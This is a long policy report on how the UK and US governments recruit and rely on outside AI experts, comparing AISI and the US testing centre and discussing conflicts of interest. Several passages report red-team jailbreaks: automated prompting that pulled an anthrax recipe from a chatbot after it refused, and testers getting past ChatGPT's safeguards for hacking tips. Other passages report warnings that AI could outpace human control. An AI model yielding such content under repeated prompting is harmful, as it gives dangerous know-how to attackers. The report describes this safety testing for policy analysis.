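A two-year loan would be better value if the university agreed to it. The second year would need no new negotiation, and the professor would already have the clearance and know the staff. The Center could also start the clearance as soon as it chose the professor, before the lawyers had finished.

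### British secondments and joint posts

The UK AI Security Institute has also offered technical posts as secondments. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it advertised one at £85,000 to £135,000 a year and another at £105,000 to £135,000. Both lasted 12 to 24 months, could be part-time, and were also open to civil servants on loan from elsewhere in government.

Roughly half the pay in these adverts was an allowance on top of the basic salary. The British institute set a salary range for the job, whereas NSF in the US matches what a professor already earns. Many younger British academics would probably have got a pay rise, which would have made them easier to recruit but perhaps less keen to return to their universities.

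The institute says its 100 or more technical staff come from companies, universities and non-profits, but it does not say how many are on loan. The adverts show that it was willing to borrow people, but not how often universities lent them.

Some people hold a university post and a government role at the same time. Jade Leung is a recent example, described in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the end of September 2026, Leung stepped back from two full-time jobs, as the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer. Leung then became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, while holding a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

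Here a government expert has taken a university post, the reverse of a normal secondment. The government keeps the advice of someone who knows its testing work from the inside and whom it might otherwise have lost entirely. But someone with two jobs has less time for each and has to keep track of what they can discuss in each. The arrangement is also too new to judge.

Academics can work closely with the AI Security Institute without leaving their universities. In 2024 the institute listed joint projects with Sergey Levine at Berkeley, on making models less deceptive, and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, on making models "unlearn" things. A university gives up much less for a joint project than for a secondment. Joint projects are probably enough when the government wants help with a method, but not when it needs someone on hand to interpret a worrying result the same day.

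### How many academics are lent, and what they do

Nobody knows how many academics are on loan to the US government. The General Services Administration notes that agencies don't have to send their loan agreements to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that OPM's data were incomplete and inaccurate. GAO recommended a proper count, but OPM refused, partly because of the paperwork it would create for agencies. GAO reported no change as of May 2024.

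Most agencies seem to borrow few people. GAO looked at four agencies it had picked as likely to borrow often: the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA and GSA. People on loan made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at these agencies. They included leading scientists and professors who ran highly technical projects, so their influence may be out of proportion to their small number.

NSF borrows far more. It had between 162 and 190 rotators under the Act at the end of each year from 2008 to 2017, or about 12% of its staff. Most ran research programmes, which involved finding outside experts to review proposals and recommending which proposals to fund. Others were senior managers, and in November 2017 they led six of the agency's seven scientific directorates.

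Some temporary outsiders at the National Science Foundation (NSF) had more authority than the rules allow. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) found that 27 of them directly supervised 197 people in October 2024, although the Office of Personnel Management had made clear in 2022 that they couldn't appraise, reward or discipline federal staff. NSF agreed to fix this. A government can still put a borrowed professor in charge of a testing project, but a permanent official has to handle the team's appraisals, rewards and discipline.

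It is hard to say how well the loans worked. GAO found in 2018 that NSF had not fully evaluated its rotators, partly because they are hard to distinguish from other staff. NSF's inspector general had earlier calculated that using rotators cost $6.7 million more in 2012 than hiring permanent staff would have, and it is unknown whether they were worth the extra money.

There are no good government-wide figures on how many researchers on loan return to their universities, because OPM can't count how many leave them. The terms of the loan encourage researchers to return, since they keep their university job and benefits, and the assignment ends automatically if they resign from the university. But the agreement can't make them stay there afterwards.

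NSF's record shows that an agency can borrow well over a hundred academics at a time for many years. It is weaker evidence that this would work for AI testing, because professors already do work similar to choosing between grant proposals but don't usually test unreleased models against a deadline.

Borrowed staff are also easy to cut. E&E News' *NSF initiates more layoffs amid major agency shake-up* describes a memo setting out a plan to shrink NSF's temporary workforce, which includes its rotators, from 368 people to 70. The route was still in use in May 2026, when the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Program Director (IPA) Job in Alexandria, VA* advertised a post under the Act paying $174,922 to $209,600. The post was non-supervisory, unlike those the office had complained about.

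### A reserve corps of cleared experts

Without advance preparation, none of these routes would bring in many academics within days. The Institute for Law and AI therefore proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, a group of experts from universities, companies and non-profits whom the government would vet and clear in advance.

It would work roughly as follows:

1. A permanent office in a government agency recruits people with the skills an AI emergency might require.
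2. The office deals with their clearances and conflicts of interest in advance.
3. Members keep their normal jobs, but take part in joint exercises with officials, perhaps twice a year. The Institute suggests holding these alongside big AI conferences, which many members would attend anyway.
4. In an emergency, the office calls up the members it needs. They serve as special government employees for up to 130 days a year, with job protection like that of military reservists.
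5. The government pays them at federal rates, and their employers can top this up.

The proposal moves the slow steps to a time when delay does little harm. Agencies also wouldn't have to compete for the same few people during a crisis.

The hardest part may be getting universities to release their researchers. If hackers stole the weights of a dangerous model, every agency would want the same specialists, and so might the universities' own security teams. A university is unlikely to let much of its AI faculty leave at once, so the office should probably recruit only one or two people from each department and agree in advance on who will cover their teaching.

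Members also need practice at working together. Former officials told the Institute that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination, because people from different institutions don't know who is in charge or what their own role is. Two exercises a year would help, provided members tested recent models in them. A reservist who had last seen a government test three years earlier would have out-of-date skills, even with a valid clearance.

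Choosing a host for the scheme is also difficult. The White House has prestige, but a new president could drop the scheme. The Department of Homeland Security handles emergencies, but several researchers at AI companies said they would be less willing to join a programme it ran. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has AI expertise but little experience of crises. The institute would probably attract academics most easily, and it could borrow emergency planners from elsewhere.

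Congress would also need to provide funding and, ideally, pass a new law. The idea has a precedent in cybersecurity. NIST's *If agencies let cyber employees temporarily leave their jobs* describes a bill that would have let the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security recruit civilian reservists and call them up during large cyberattacks.

A smaller federal scheme let government cybersecurity staff work temporarily at other agencies. According to HSToday's *Federal Cyber Workforce Rotation Program Failed to Gain Broad Agency Adoption*, 634 people had applied for at least 106 advertised positions by May 2026, but only eight got approval to go. OPM has in effect suspended the scheme. Outside academics would probably be harder to place, since these applicants already worked for the government.

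The government could first test the idea on a small scale by clearing about 30 academics under existing rules, putting them on call and running an unannounced exercise to see how many turned up within three days. This would show, before a real emergency, whether most of them could get away from their universities.

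## Does a government need its own experts to use outside ones?

A government that pays academics or asks their advice still needs someone on its own staff who can understand their work. People disagree about how many such staff it needs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has over 100 technical staff, while its American equivalent had slightly over 20 staff in late 2025, so comparing the two countries is a rough test of how much the number matters.

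### Absorptive capacity

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal popularized the idea of absorptive capacity in a 1990 paper of that name. They argued that companies do research to understand what others invent, as well as to invent things themselves. A firm with no chemists can read a rival's chemistry patents, but it won't know which ones matter or what to do with them.

A firm can't easily buy this ability at the last minute. Its staff know some things that are specific to the firm, such as what its machines can do, and a new consultant doesn't. Skills also build on earlier skills. A firm that ignores a fast-moving field for a few years may become unable to tell that it's falling behind, and so see no reason to catch up.

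Cohen and Levinthal also thought that in a settled field, one or two people who follow outside research and translate it for their colleagues may be enough. But when a field changes quickly and unpredictably, as frontier AI does, they thought a firm should have many different staff in touch with the outside world.

The paper's evidence came from American manufacturers, which tended to do more research of their own where outside knowledge was harder to learn. This fits the theory but is fairly indirect evidence for it. A company can also use its sales figures to judge whether it has understood an outside idea, whereas a ministry may never find out. The paper gives a good reason for a government to employ some experts, but no way to calculate how many.

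The reasoning seems to carry over to AI testing. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked directly. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. An official with no experience of testing might have stopped at the refusal. If a university team had reported that the chatbot refused, the same official wouldn't have known to ask how many prompts it had tried.

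Officials without technical knowledge have similar trouble with grants and panels. They can ask other academics to review grant proposals, but those reviewers will be better at judging whether the science is sound than whether the department could use it. If two professors on a panel disagree about a model, an official who can't follow the argument will probably side with the more famous one. A third opinion helps if there is time to get one and the third professor doesn't share the others' blind spots, but all three may be guessing if the model hasn't been released.

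### The case for a small team

The opposing view is that in-house teams are expensive and hard to keep, and that their knowledge soon goes out of date. On this view, a government should employ perhaps a dozen good people who know which outside experts to call, and spend the rest of the money on universities and contractors.

Employing experts in government is expensive. The AI Security Institute (AISI) receives £66 million a year, which would pay for nearly 150 grants of the Alignment Project's average size. High salaries are not the main reason. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000, so 100 people on the maximum would cost £14.5 million before pensions and taxes, less than a quarter of the budget. The rest has to cover other staff, research grants and all other costs.

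Knowledge goes out of date faster for some government staff than for others. A researcher who leaves a company to join a government soon loses touch with how that company trains its models, but someone who tests each new model before its release stays more current than almost any professor.

Keeping people is probably the hardest part. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, for a new American research centre, notes that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the cap on most federal salaries. Senior researchers get five times the cap or more. Some AISI staff have admirably turned down multimillion-dollar packages, but they call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave.

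An in-house team can also become inward-looking. Cohen and Levinthal warned that people who share a specialised language communicate well with each other but may stop listening to outsiders. A government could spend £66 million a year on a team that ignores the universities it was meant to learn from.

Both sides want some experts inside government and strong links to experts outside it, so they mostly disagree about how large the in-house team should be. A dozen people could probably judge a professor's advice in an ordinary week, but they could not also test a new model in a few days, run a grant competition with 800 applicants and brief ministers during an emergency.

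### The UK's large team

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth and soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. That year the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and told him that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. In November Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security".

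By the spring of 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT (2026), its parent department. It also had access agreements with the major developers. Some of its staff came from intelligence agencies, so officials may be able to ask a colleague whether an academic's claim about hacking is plausible.

AISI's scientists use outside experts in several ways. They wrote the questions for the Alignment Project and helped applicants improve their proposals. They have an advisory board that includes Yoshua Bengio and people from national security, and they know enough to argue with it. They also publish Inspect, a free software platform for testing models. If a professor writes a new test in Inspect, AISI's staff should be able to run it without rebuilding it, which can determine whether officials use the test on the next model or just file the paper away.

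The institute can work quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. No grant-holder or panel described so far has produced new evidence about a restricted model nearly as quickly.

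The AI Security Institute also advises the prime minister. At the end of November 2026, its directors briefed Andy Burnham on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view, which they called highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

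Burnham read out their conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. A prime minister's response rarely follows expert advice so closely. But it's hard to know how much the letter changed Burnham's mind, because he had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and a serious cyberattack had just hit a British ministry.

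AISI's knowledge has a large gap, though. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers don't receive information about how leading models are trained, while AISI's website mentions "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if developers explain their general safety methods but keep the details of training to themselves. Suppose a developer says it removed virology papers from a model's training data. AISI can ask the model thousands of virology questions, but it can't check the claim directly without the data. AISI already has over 100 technical staff, and hiring more wouldn't solve this problem because it has no regulatory powers and can't demand the records.

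AISI has also had trouble keeping staff. The departures probably ended plans for a second round of the Alignment Project, and two new directors replaced an interim director in 2026. The institute's main work continued, which would have been difficult for a team of a dozen. Supporters of small teams could fairly say that the lost round shows the danger of relying on staff who may leave. But it also supports Cohen and Levinthal's argument, since AISI still wanted to fund academics and seems to have lacked the people to do it properly.

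The government has responded by spending more. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October, without giving the number of years the money would cover. Spread over four years, it would raise AISI's annual budget by almost half.

### The US's small team

The American equivalent, which dates from the same period, began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

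The Center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is very little for the country where most frontier companies are based. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support. A company about to release a powerful model has some reason to want a competent government tester, if only because an incompetent one might miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

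Leadership has been a bigger problem than money in 2026. In April the Center hired a director and fired them within days. Chris Fall took over that month and resigned in July. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), an official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary, and the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks. The post was still vacant in early November.

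NIST's director, Arvind Raman, is running the Center in the meantime. Raman was dean of engineering at Purdue University before joining the government (NIST, 2026). This puts an academic in charge of American frontier AI testing, but one who also has to run the rest of NIST. Fall has since joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, which announced the move in October (CSIS, 2026). Officials could still ask Fall for advice, but the Center at NIST would need someone with the time to do so.

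The Center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Congress began asking why in August, but the reason is still unclear. The halt makes outside experts less useful to the government. A university researcher who can't see what the Center tested can't point out a flaw in the method or suggest a better test, and may spend a year on a question the Center has already answered.

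The White House has taken a more direct role in the Center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, describes a plan for three of the Center's senior officials to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the Center. In November, ABC News reported, citing two former officials, that the administration had asked the Center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

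A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Worries about political control aside, this reasoning has some merit. Experts are more useful when they work near decision-makers, and AISI benefits from the prime minister's attention. The move could also bring the Center more money. But if the Center still has only around 20 staff, losing three senior people could leave its testing team short of the experience it needs to work with outsiders.

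The administration also wants companies to do more of the work themselves. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes an agreement with six frontier developers that may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies. If an industry body writes the standards, someone in government will have to judge whether they are strict enough, and the Center is the obvious candidate.

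All this is bad for the Center, but it doesn't quite refute the case for a small team, which assumes a stable group with good outside links. The United States has excellent universities and national laboratories, but the Center has been too unstable to make the most of them. The fairest criticism is that small teams are fragile. A director's departure or a transfer of three people matters far more in an office of 20 than in one of 100.

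### How far the comparison goes

Pay explains less of the difference between the UK and the US than one might expect. AISI's maximum salary is worth about $195,000, almost the same as the ordinary federal salary cap, and the UK hired over 100 technical staff on that scale in under three years. The same salary is less attractive in Washington because American experts can earn more elsewhere, but a government that says it can't build a large team on civil-service pay should have to explain how AISI did it.

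Changes of government don't explain everything either. AISI has outlasted two changes of prime minister, one of which brought a different party to power. The American body survived a change of president, though with a new name and narrower political support.

The comparison can't show that having more experts led to better decisions, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. The United States has more experts in its intelligence agencies and national laboratories, and its developers have to obey American law whatever the Center does. There is also no agreed measure of a good decision about AI, so even a clear difference between the two governments' policies wouldn't show which had used its experts better.

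The European Union may offer a better test of the small-team view. Its AI Office relies on a small evaluation unit, backed by the Scientific Panel and contractors. If the office can investigate OpenAI and Anthropic competently this way, a government may not need 100 technical staff of its own. The first investigations are still under way.

### Why developers let government testers in

British and American testers depend largely on developers' consent for early access. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered major new models before and after release. Britain's AISI has similar arrangements and has expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind. Neither institute has the EU's power to fine a developer that refuses.

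In return, developers get testing of a quality they would otherwise have to pay for, and they can learn of weaknesses before criminals exploit them. In the spring of 2026, AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking tips. The team tells the companies what it finds. Xander Davies, who leads it, said the companies then try to fix the problem and report back.

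A government also knows things that a company doesn't. For example, intelligence officers can tell testers which attacks hostile states are attempting. Politics presumably matters too, since a company that cooperates with a government's testers is better placed to argue against stricter laws and may hope to sell its models to that government.

University researchers can offer some of this, since a good professor can break a model's safeguards too. The reasons they seldom get early access are partly guesswork, but some practical difficulties are clear. A developer can negotiate one agreement with an institute that has vetted staff and secure computers, whereas a panel of 60 may have dozens of employers, and a grant-holder normally wants to publish. Each new group adds to the risk of leaks and the work for the developer's staff. A company may also worry that an academic will announce an alarming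 finding before the company has fixed the problem, while AISI keeps a lot of its research private.

Nationality may also matter. Several other countries' AI institutes didn't get to test Mythos, so having an institute doesn't guarantee access. AISI's size, record and close relations with the companies probably helped.

### Passing the access on

AISI can't share its access with an outside academic unless the developer agrees, because the developer granted that access to the institute. A professor on loan to AISI is a partial exception, because they work as a member of staff under the same restrictions.

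AISI can more easily tell academics which questions it found important in private testing, without revealing the results. It can also run their tests on closed models and invite them into joint studies. Even a hint that one kind of test has stopped working would save a university team months.

The AI Security Institute can also help academics make better use of the models they can get. It compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models, and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A professor who studies hacking can therefore learn a good deal from a model that is about half a year behind. The comparison covers only hacking, so a biologist can't use it to judge how far behind open-weight models are on pathogens.

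Burnham has offered AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries. AISI's staff could help a small government that has no institute of its own by explaining what a worrying test result means or checking a developer's published claims. The small government would still need someone who could describe its problem well enough for AISI to help. It also wouldn't get access to an unreleased model unless the developer agreed.

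### A national laboratory for the United States

To get more experts without changing civil-service pay, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a National AI Laboratory. It would be a *federally funded research and development center*, an organisation that an outside body runs for the government long term, as the California Institute of Technology does with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Such a laboratory can compete with companies for staff more easily than a government office can, and can offer researchers the freedom to publish. The Federation notes that many top industry researchers have been looking for university jobs despite much lower salaries, so freedom may attract some people whom a federal salary wouldn't.

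The laboratory would test models, develop standards, respond to emergencies and do longer-term research. The Federation suggests two sizes. A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University with roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Neither version would need to train a frontier model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, because most testing uses models that others have already trained.

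This would give governments much of what they want from both universities and an in-house institute. Its researchers could spend years on a hard problem and still be available when a new model arrived. They would have no teaching duties to return to. Some would probably need security clearances, though the Federation thinks much of the work could be unclassified.

A new laboratory would also take about 18 months to open after its announcement, judging by recent centres of this kind, so one announced in January 2027 would open around the middle of 2028. Developers would have to agree to give it access, and it would have no track record to reassure them.

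The proposal doesn't remove the need for experts inside government. Federal rules allow an agency to sponsor such a centre only if the agency has enough expertise to evaluate its work, which matches Cohen and Levinthal's argument. An expert panel cited by the Federation found that the best sponsors set the objectives and let the laboratory choose its methods. A sponsor that doesn't understand the research will struggle to do this, and may either approve whatever the laboratory suggests or interfere in the details. The Energy Department tightened its supervision of its laboratories after complaints about how it managed them, and then faced complaints of micromanagement.

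The Federation wanted the Center to supervise the laboratory and regularly exchange staff with it. That plan was reasonable when the Federation proposed it, but the Center has since become much less stable, and it would oversee a laboratory that might have 13 times its budget. Congress would probably need to strengthen the Center first, or start with the prototype and let the Center and the laboratory grow together.

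## Can funded researchers and advisers stay independent?

A government wants outside experts partly to tell it things that officials or AI companies would rather not mention. This is harder for an academic who depends on an AI company, the government itself or a charity with a policy aim. Such a tie is a *conflict of interest* if it could bias the academic's judgement, even if it never does.

| Pressure from | Grant-holder | Panel member | Researcher on loan |
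|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | May want a company's next grant, or continued use of its models | May own shares in a company whose model the panel discusses | May hope for a job at a company whose models they test |
| The government | Can lose the grant | Can lose the seat | Can lose the post, and may need permission to publish |
| Charities | May choose topics that a charity likes to fund | May work at a centre that a charity pays for | May come from such a centre and expect to go back |

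Few of these pressures involve threats or bribes. Someone who would never change a result for money may still choose a question that a funder likes. The American tobacco industry took advantage of this. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the industry's research council announced in 1986 that it had spent over $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this was good science, but most of the money went to projects unrelated to the health effects of smoking.

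### OpenAI's money in the Alignment Project

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the first round of the UK's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total and enough to pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the money does not create a new selection process or "influence the existing process", and only lets the fund support more projects that had already been vetted.

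OpenAI had no obvious chance to shape AISI's research questions and probably came too late to affect the ranking. AISI published the questions in July 2025 and planned to choose the winners in November, while OpenAI announced its grant the following February.

However, funders could already take part in selection under AISI's 2025 guidance. An independent panel assessed the final proposals, but each funder could also "review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were both funders by then. The guidance doesn't specify how much those scores counted, so a company could have influenced the selection without changing the process. There is no evidence that one did, and AISI could settle the question by publishing which funders scored proposals.

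Only one of the seven advisory board members listed by the UK government works at Google DeepMind, and most of the board are professors.

OpenAI's reasons for giving the money are reasonable. It wants outsiders to explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, including work that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. Irving makes a similar case for funding academics. OpenAI also gets good publicity from the funding.

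A more lasting worry is that AISI tests OpenAI's models and now has a reason to want another donation from the company. The donation is less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget, and AISI passes the money on to researchers, so OpenAI's leverage seems small. After the donation, AISI's testers still talked publicly about breaking through ChatGPT's safeguards. A government fund that couldn't run without company money would be easier to influence. The simplest protection is to pool all company contributions and give the companies no vote on how the money is spent.

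### How many AI academics have company ties

Abdalla and Abdalla tried to measure individual academics' ties to large technology companies. They searched the websites and CVs of the 267 research professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for links to 14 such companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

They could trace the research funding of 149 professors, and 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. When they also counted funding during doctoral or postdoctoral work and any past job, including internships, the figure rose to 125 out of 148 (84%). By this broader count, the figure was 32 out of 33 among professors who had published on the ethics of AI.

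These percentages are probably too high. Abdalla and Abdalla left out professors whose websites gave too little information, and a professor with a company award is likely to mention it. If none of the missing professors had any ties, the 52% would fall to 29% and the 84% to 47%. An internship ten years ago is a weak reason to doubt someone's advice. The figures date from 2020, before Anthropic existed, and cover only four elite universities, though governments often look for advisers at universities like these.

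Later studies counted papers instead of people. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of papers at ten leading AI conferences. From 2018 to 2022, about 10% of papers thanked a company for funding and about half thanked a public or non-profit funder. These figures are minimums, because authors sometimes leave funders out. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked at authors' employers in 58,687 papers on language technology. About 28% had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third.

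The studies don't contradict each other. A professor who takes company money for one project in ten permanently counts as having a company tie under the first method, but most of their papers show no sign of that tie.

Prominent academics may have more ties to companies than other academics. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. 21% of the authors had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but almost all of those who wrote six or more of the articles did. If AI research is similar, a government that invites the most famous professors will have advisers with more company ties than one that chooses at random.

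It is harder to say whether these ties change what academics find. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research in which studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to favour the funder as studies with no industry money. In social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found many company ties in work on how people share false news but few in work on how the platforms behave. Companies may have steered researchers towards their users' faults, or just shared more data on that subject. AI testing has some protection against bias because other researchers can repeat tests on public models, though not on unreleased ones.

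### Shares, joint posts and free access

A panel member who owns shares in an AI company loses money if the panel's warning lowers the company's value. Rules on such holdings also discourage experts from joining. The Institute for Law and AI points out that many experts hold stock options or similar interests and have little reason to give them up for a few months in government. Restrictions on their later work can also last long after the job ends.

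Joint posts with companies can also prevent advisers from telling officials what they know. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019) describes a growing number of American professors who divided their time between a university and a company, sometimes with no end date. Even some who spent only a fifth of their time at the company had signed contracts with non-disclosure and non-compete terms. A panel member with such a contract might know about a fault in a model and be unable to mention it. Officials would not learn of the fault even if the member declared the job.

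Access to models can also make academics dependent on companies. Lavinda notes that Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted accounts for scientific research groups. A professor who has built a laboratory's work around one company's model may hesitate to embarrass that company, even if nobody there would consider closing the account. Academics may not think they need to declare such access. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that most scientists know they should disclose payments and shares, but that practice varies for past funding, collaboration and special access to data.

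### Pressure from the government

A tenured professor with a government grant is fairly well protected from the government. The university pays the salary, the minister can't dismiss the professor, and the grant normally allows publication. An adviser has much less protection, because the government can end the appointment and often decides what becomes public. A researcher on loan to an agency is in between, because the agency can end the loan but the researcher has a job to return to.

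Fixed terms do not always protect advisers from dismissal. The National Science Board, which helps set NSF policy and advises the president and Congress, has existed by law since the 1950s, and its 24 members serve six-year terms. President Trump dismissed all of them on a single Friday in April 2026, according to *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics. Some members spoke publicly about their termination emails. Speaking out is easier for part-time advisers, who have other jobs, than for full-time officials.

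Tenure protects a professor's job but not their research group, because a government can cancel the grants that pay for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and equipment. In 2025 the NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants, many of them for research on diversity or misinformation. A professor who loses a grant can still criticise the government, but may no longer be able to pay their students. Other professors, including those working on AI, will notice this risk.

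The government can make academics cautious without cancelling any funding, because offending a funder is riskier when money is short. According to AIP, the NSF has lost roughly a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and the White House proposed halving its budget, then proposed a similar cut for the following year. Because AISI pays monthly in arrears, it could also put pressure on a grant-holder quickly, though there is no sign that it has done so. Professors with several funders are safer, as are those whose grants state in writing when the government may stop paying.

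In-house experts are the most exposed to political pressure, which also matters to the outsiders who work with them. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the American testing centre, then replaced Burns within days. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary that many people believed the administration's hostility to Anthropic was the reason. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's milder account, that it changed its mind while Burns was still completing the hiring process. The department also thanked Burns for being willing to serve.

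Neither account proves a political motive, but if Khanna is right, a tie to an AI company can count against an expert even when nobody fears bias. The same could happen to an academic who has worked with a company that later falls out with the government.

Khanna also asked why the centre had reportedly been unable to publish some of its assessments. The centre had stopped reporting on whether Chinese models repeat their government's propaganda, although the administration's own AI plan had told it to study this and publish results "as appropriate". By November, according to ABC News, critics worried that White House involvement could lead officials to alter or tone down the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Nobody in the article gave an example of this happening, but the worry is harder to dispel without published reports.

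A university could protect a researcher on loan by agreeing in advance which results the researcher may publish and how long officials have to object. Working with another country's institute might also help, because a government would find it harder to suppress a finding that another government already has. In July 2026, the American centre and AISI jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and published a preliminary result.

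### The dispute over charity-funded experts

Charities pay for much of the research on AI risks, and for some of the centres from which governments borrow staff. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which co-funded the NSF's AI safety programme, gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding.

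In 2021 CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House and brought in Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan came on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and helped design limits on advanced chip exports to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports this, based partly on government records.

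Critics see a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the chip limits. In a 2024 letter to several agencies about such loans, the Republican senator Ted Cruz argued that AI fellows might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people", and that large AI companies were using them to hold back competitors.

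Buchanan replied that they had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Buchanan also pointed out that Congress had created these loans to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used them to hire AI experts.

The records weaken the claim that a charity paid for this government work. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. The link to Anthropic is also weak. The chip limits could help any American developer with Chinese competitors, and Anthropic supported them only later. As the Washington Examiner notes, donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared opinion doesn't show that anybody was following orders.

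Donors can still have a large influence through the jobs they fund. If one charity pays for most of the jobs in a small field, it helps decide who becomes well known enough for a government to borrow. Officials may then hear the same view from five people who each reached it honestly. Matheny's role made this more likely, because a manager who hires from their old organisation already knows the people there and probably agrees with them. A second official with no connection to the centre could approve such loans, and the agency could borrow staff from several universities.

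Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer stands to profit personally from the stake, but if the charity keeps the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Reveals ties to companies and charities | People leave things out, and a known tie can still bias them |
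| Recusal (staying out of a decision) | Keeps someone from deciding a matter that affects their own money | Works badly when a tie affects most of what a panel discusses |
| Balanced membership | Stops one funder's outlook from dominating | Officials decide what counts as balanced |
| Open meetings | Makes it harder for a government to hide unwelcome advice | Officials have to close them to discuss secrets |
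| Arm's-length selection | Stops ministers and donors from choosing their friends | The people who do the selecting may have ties too |

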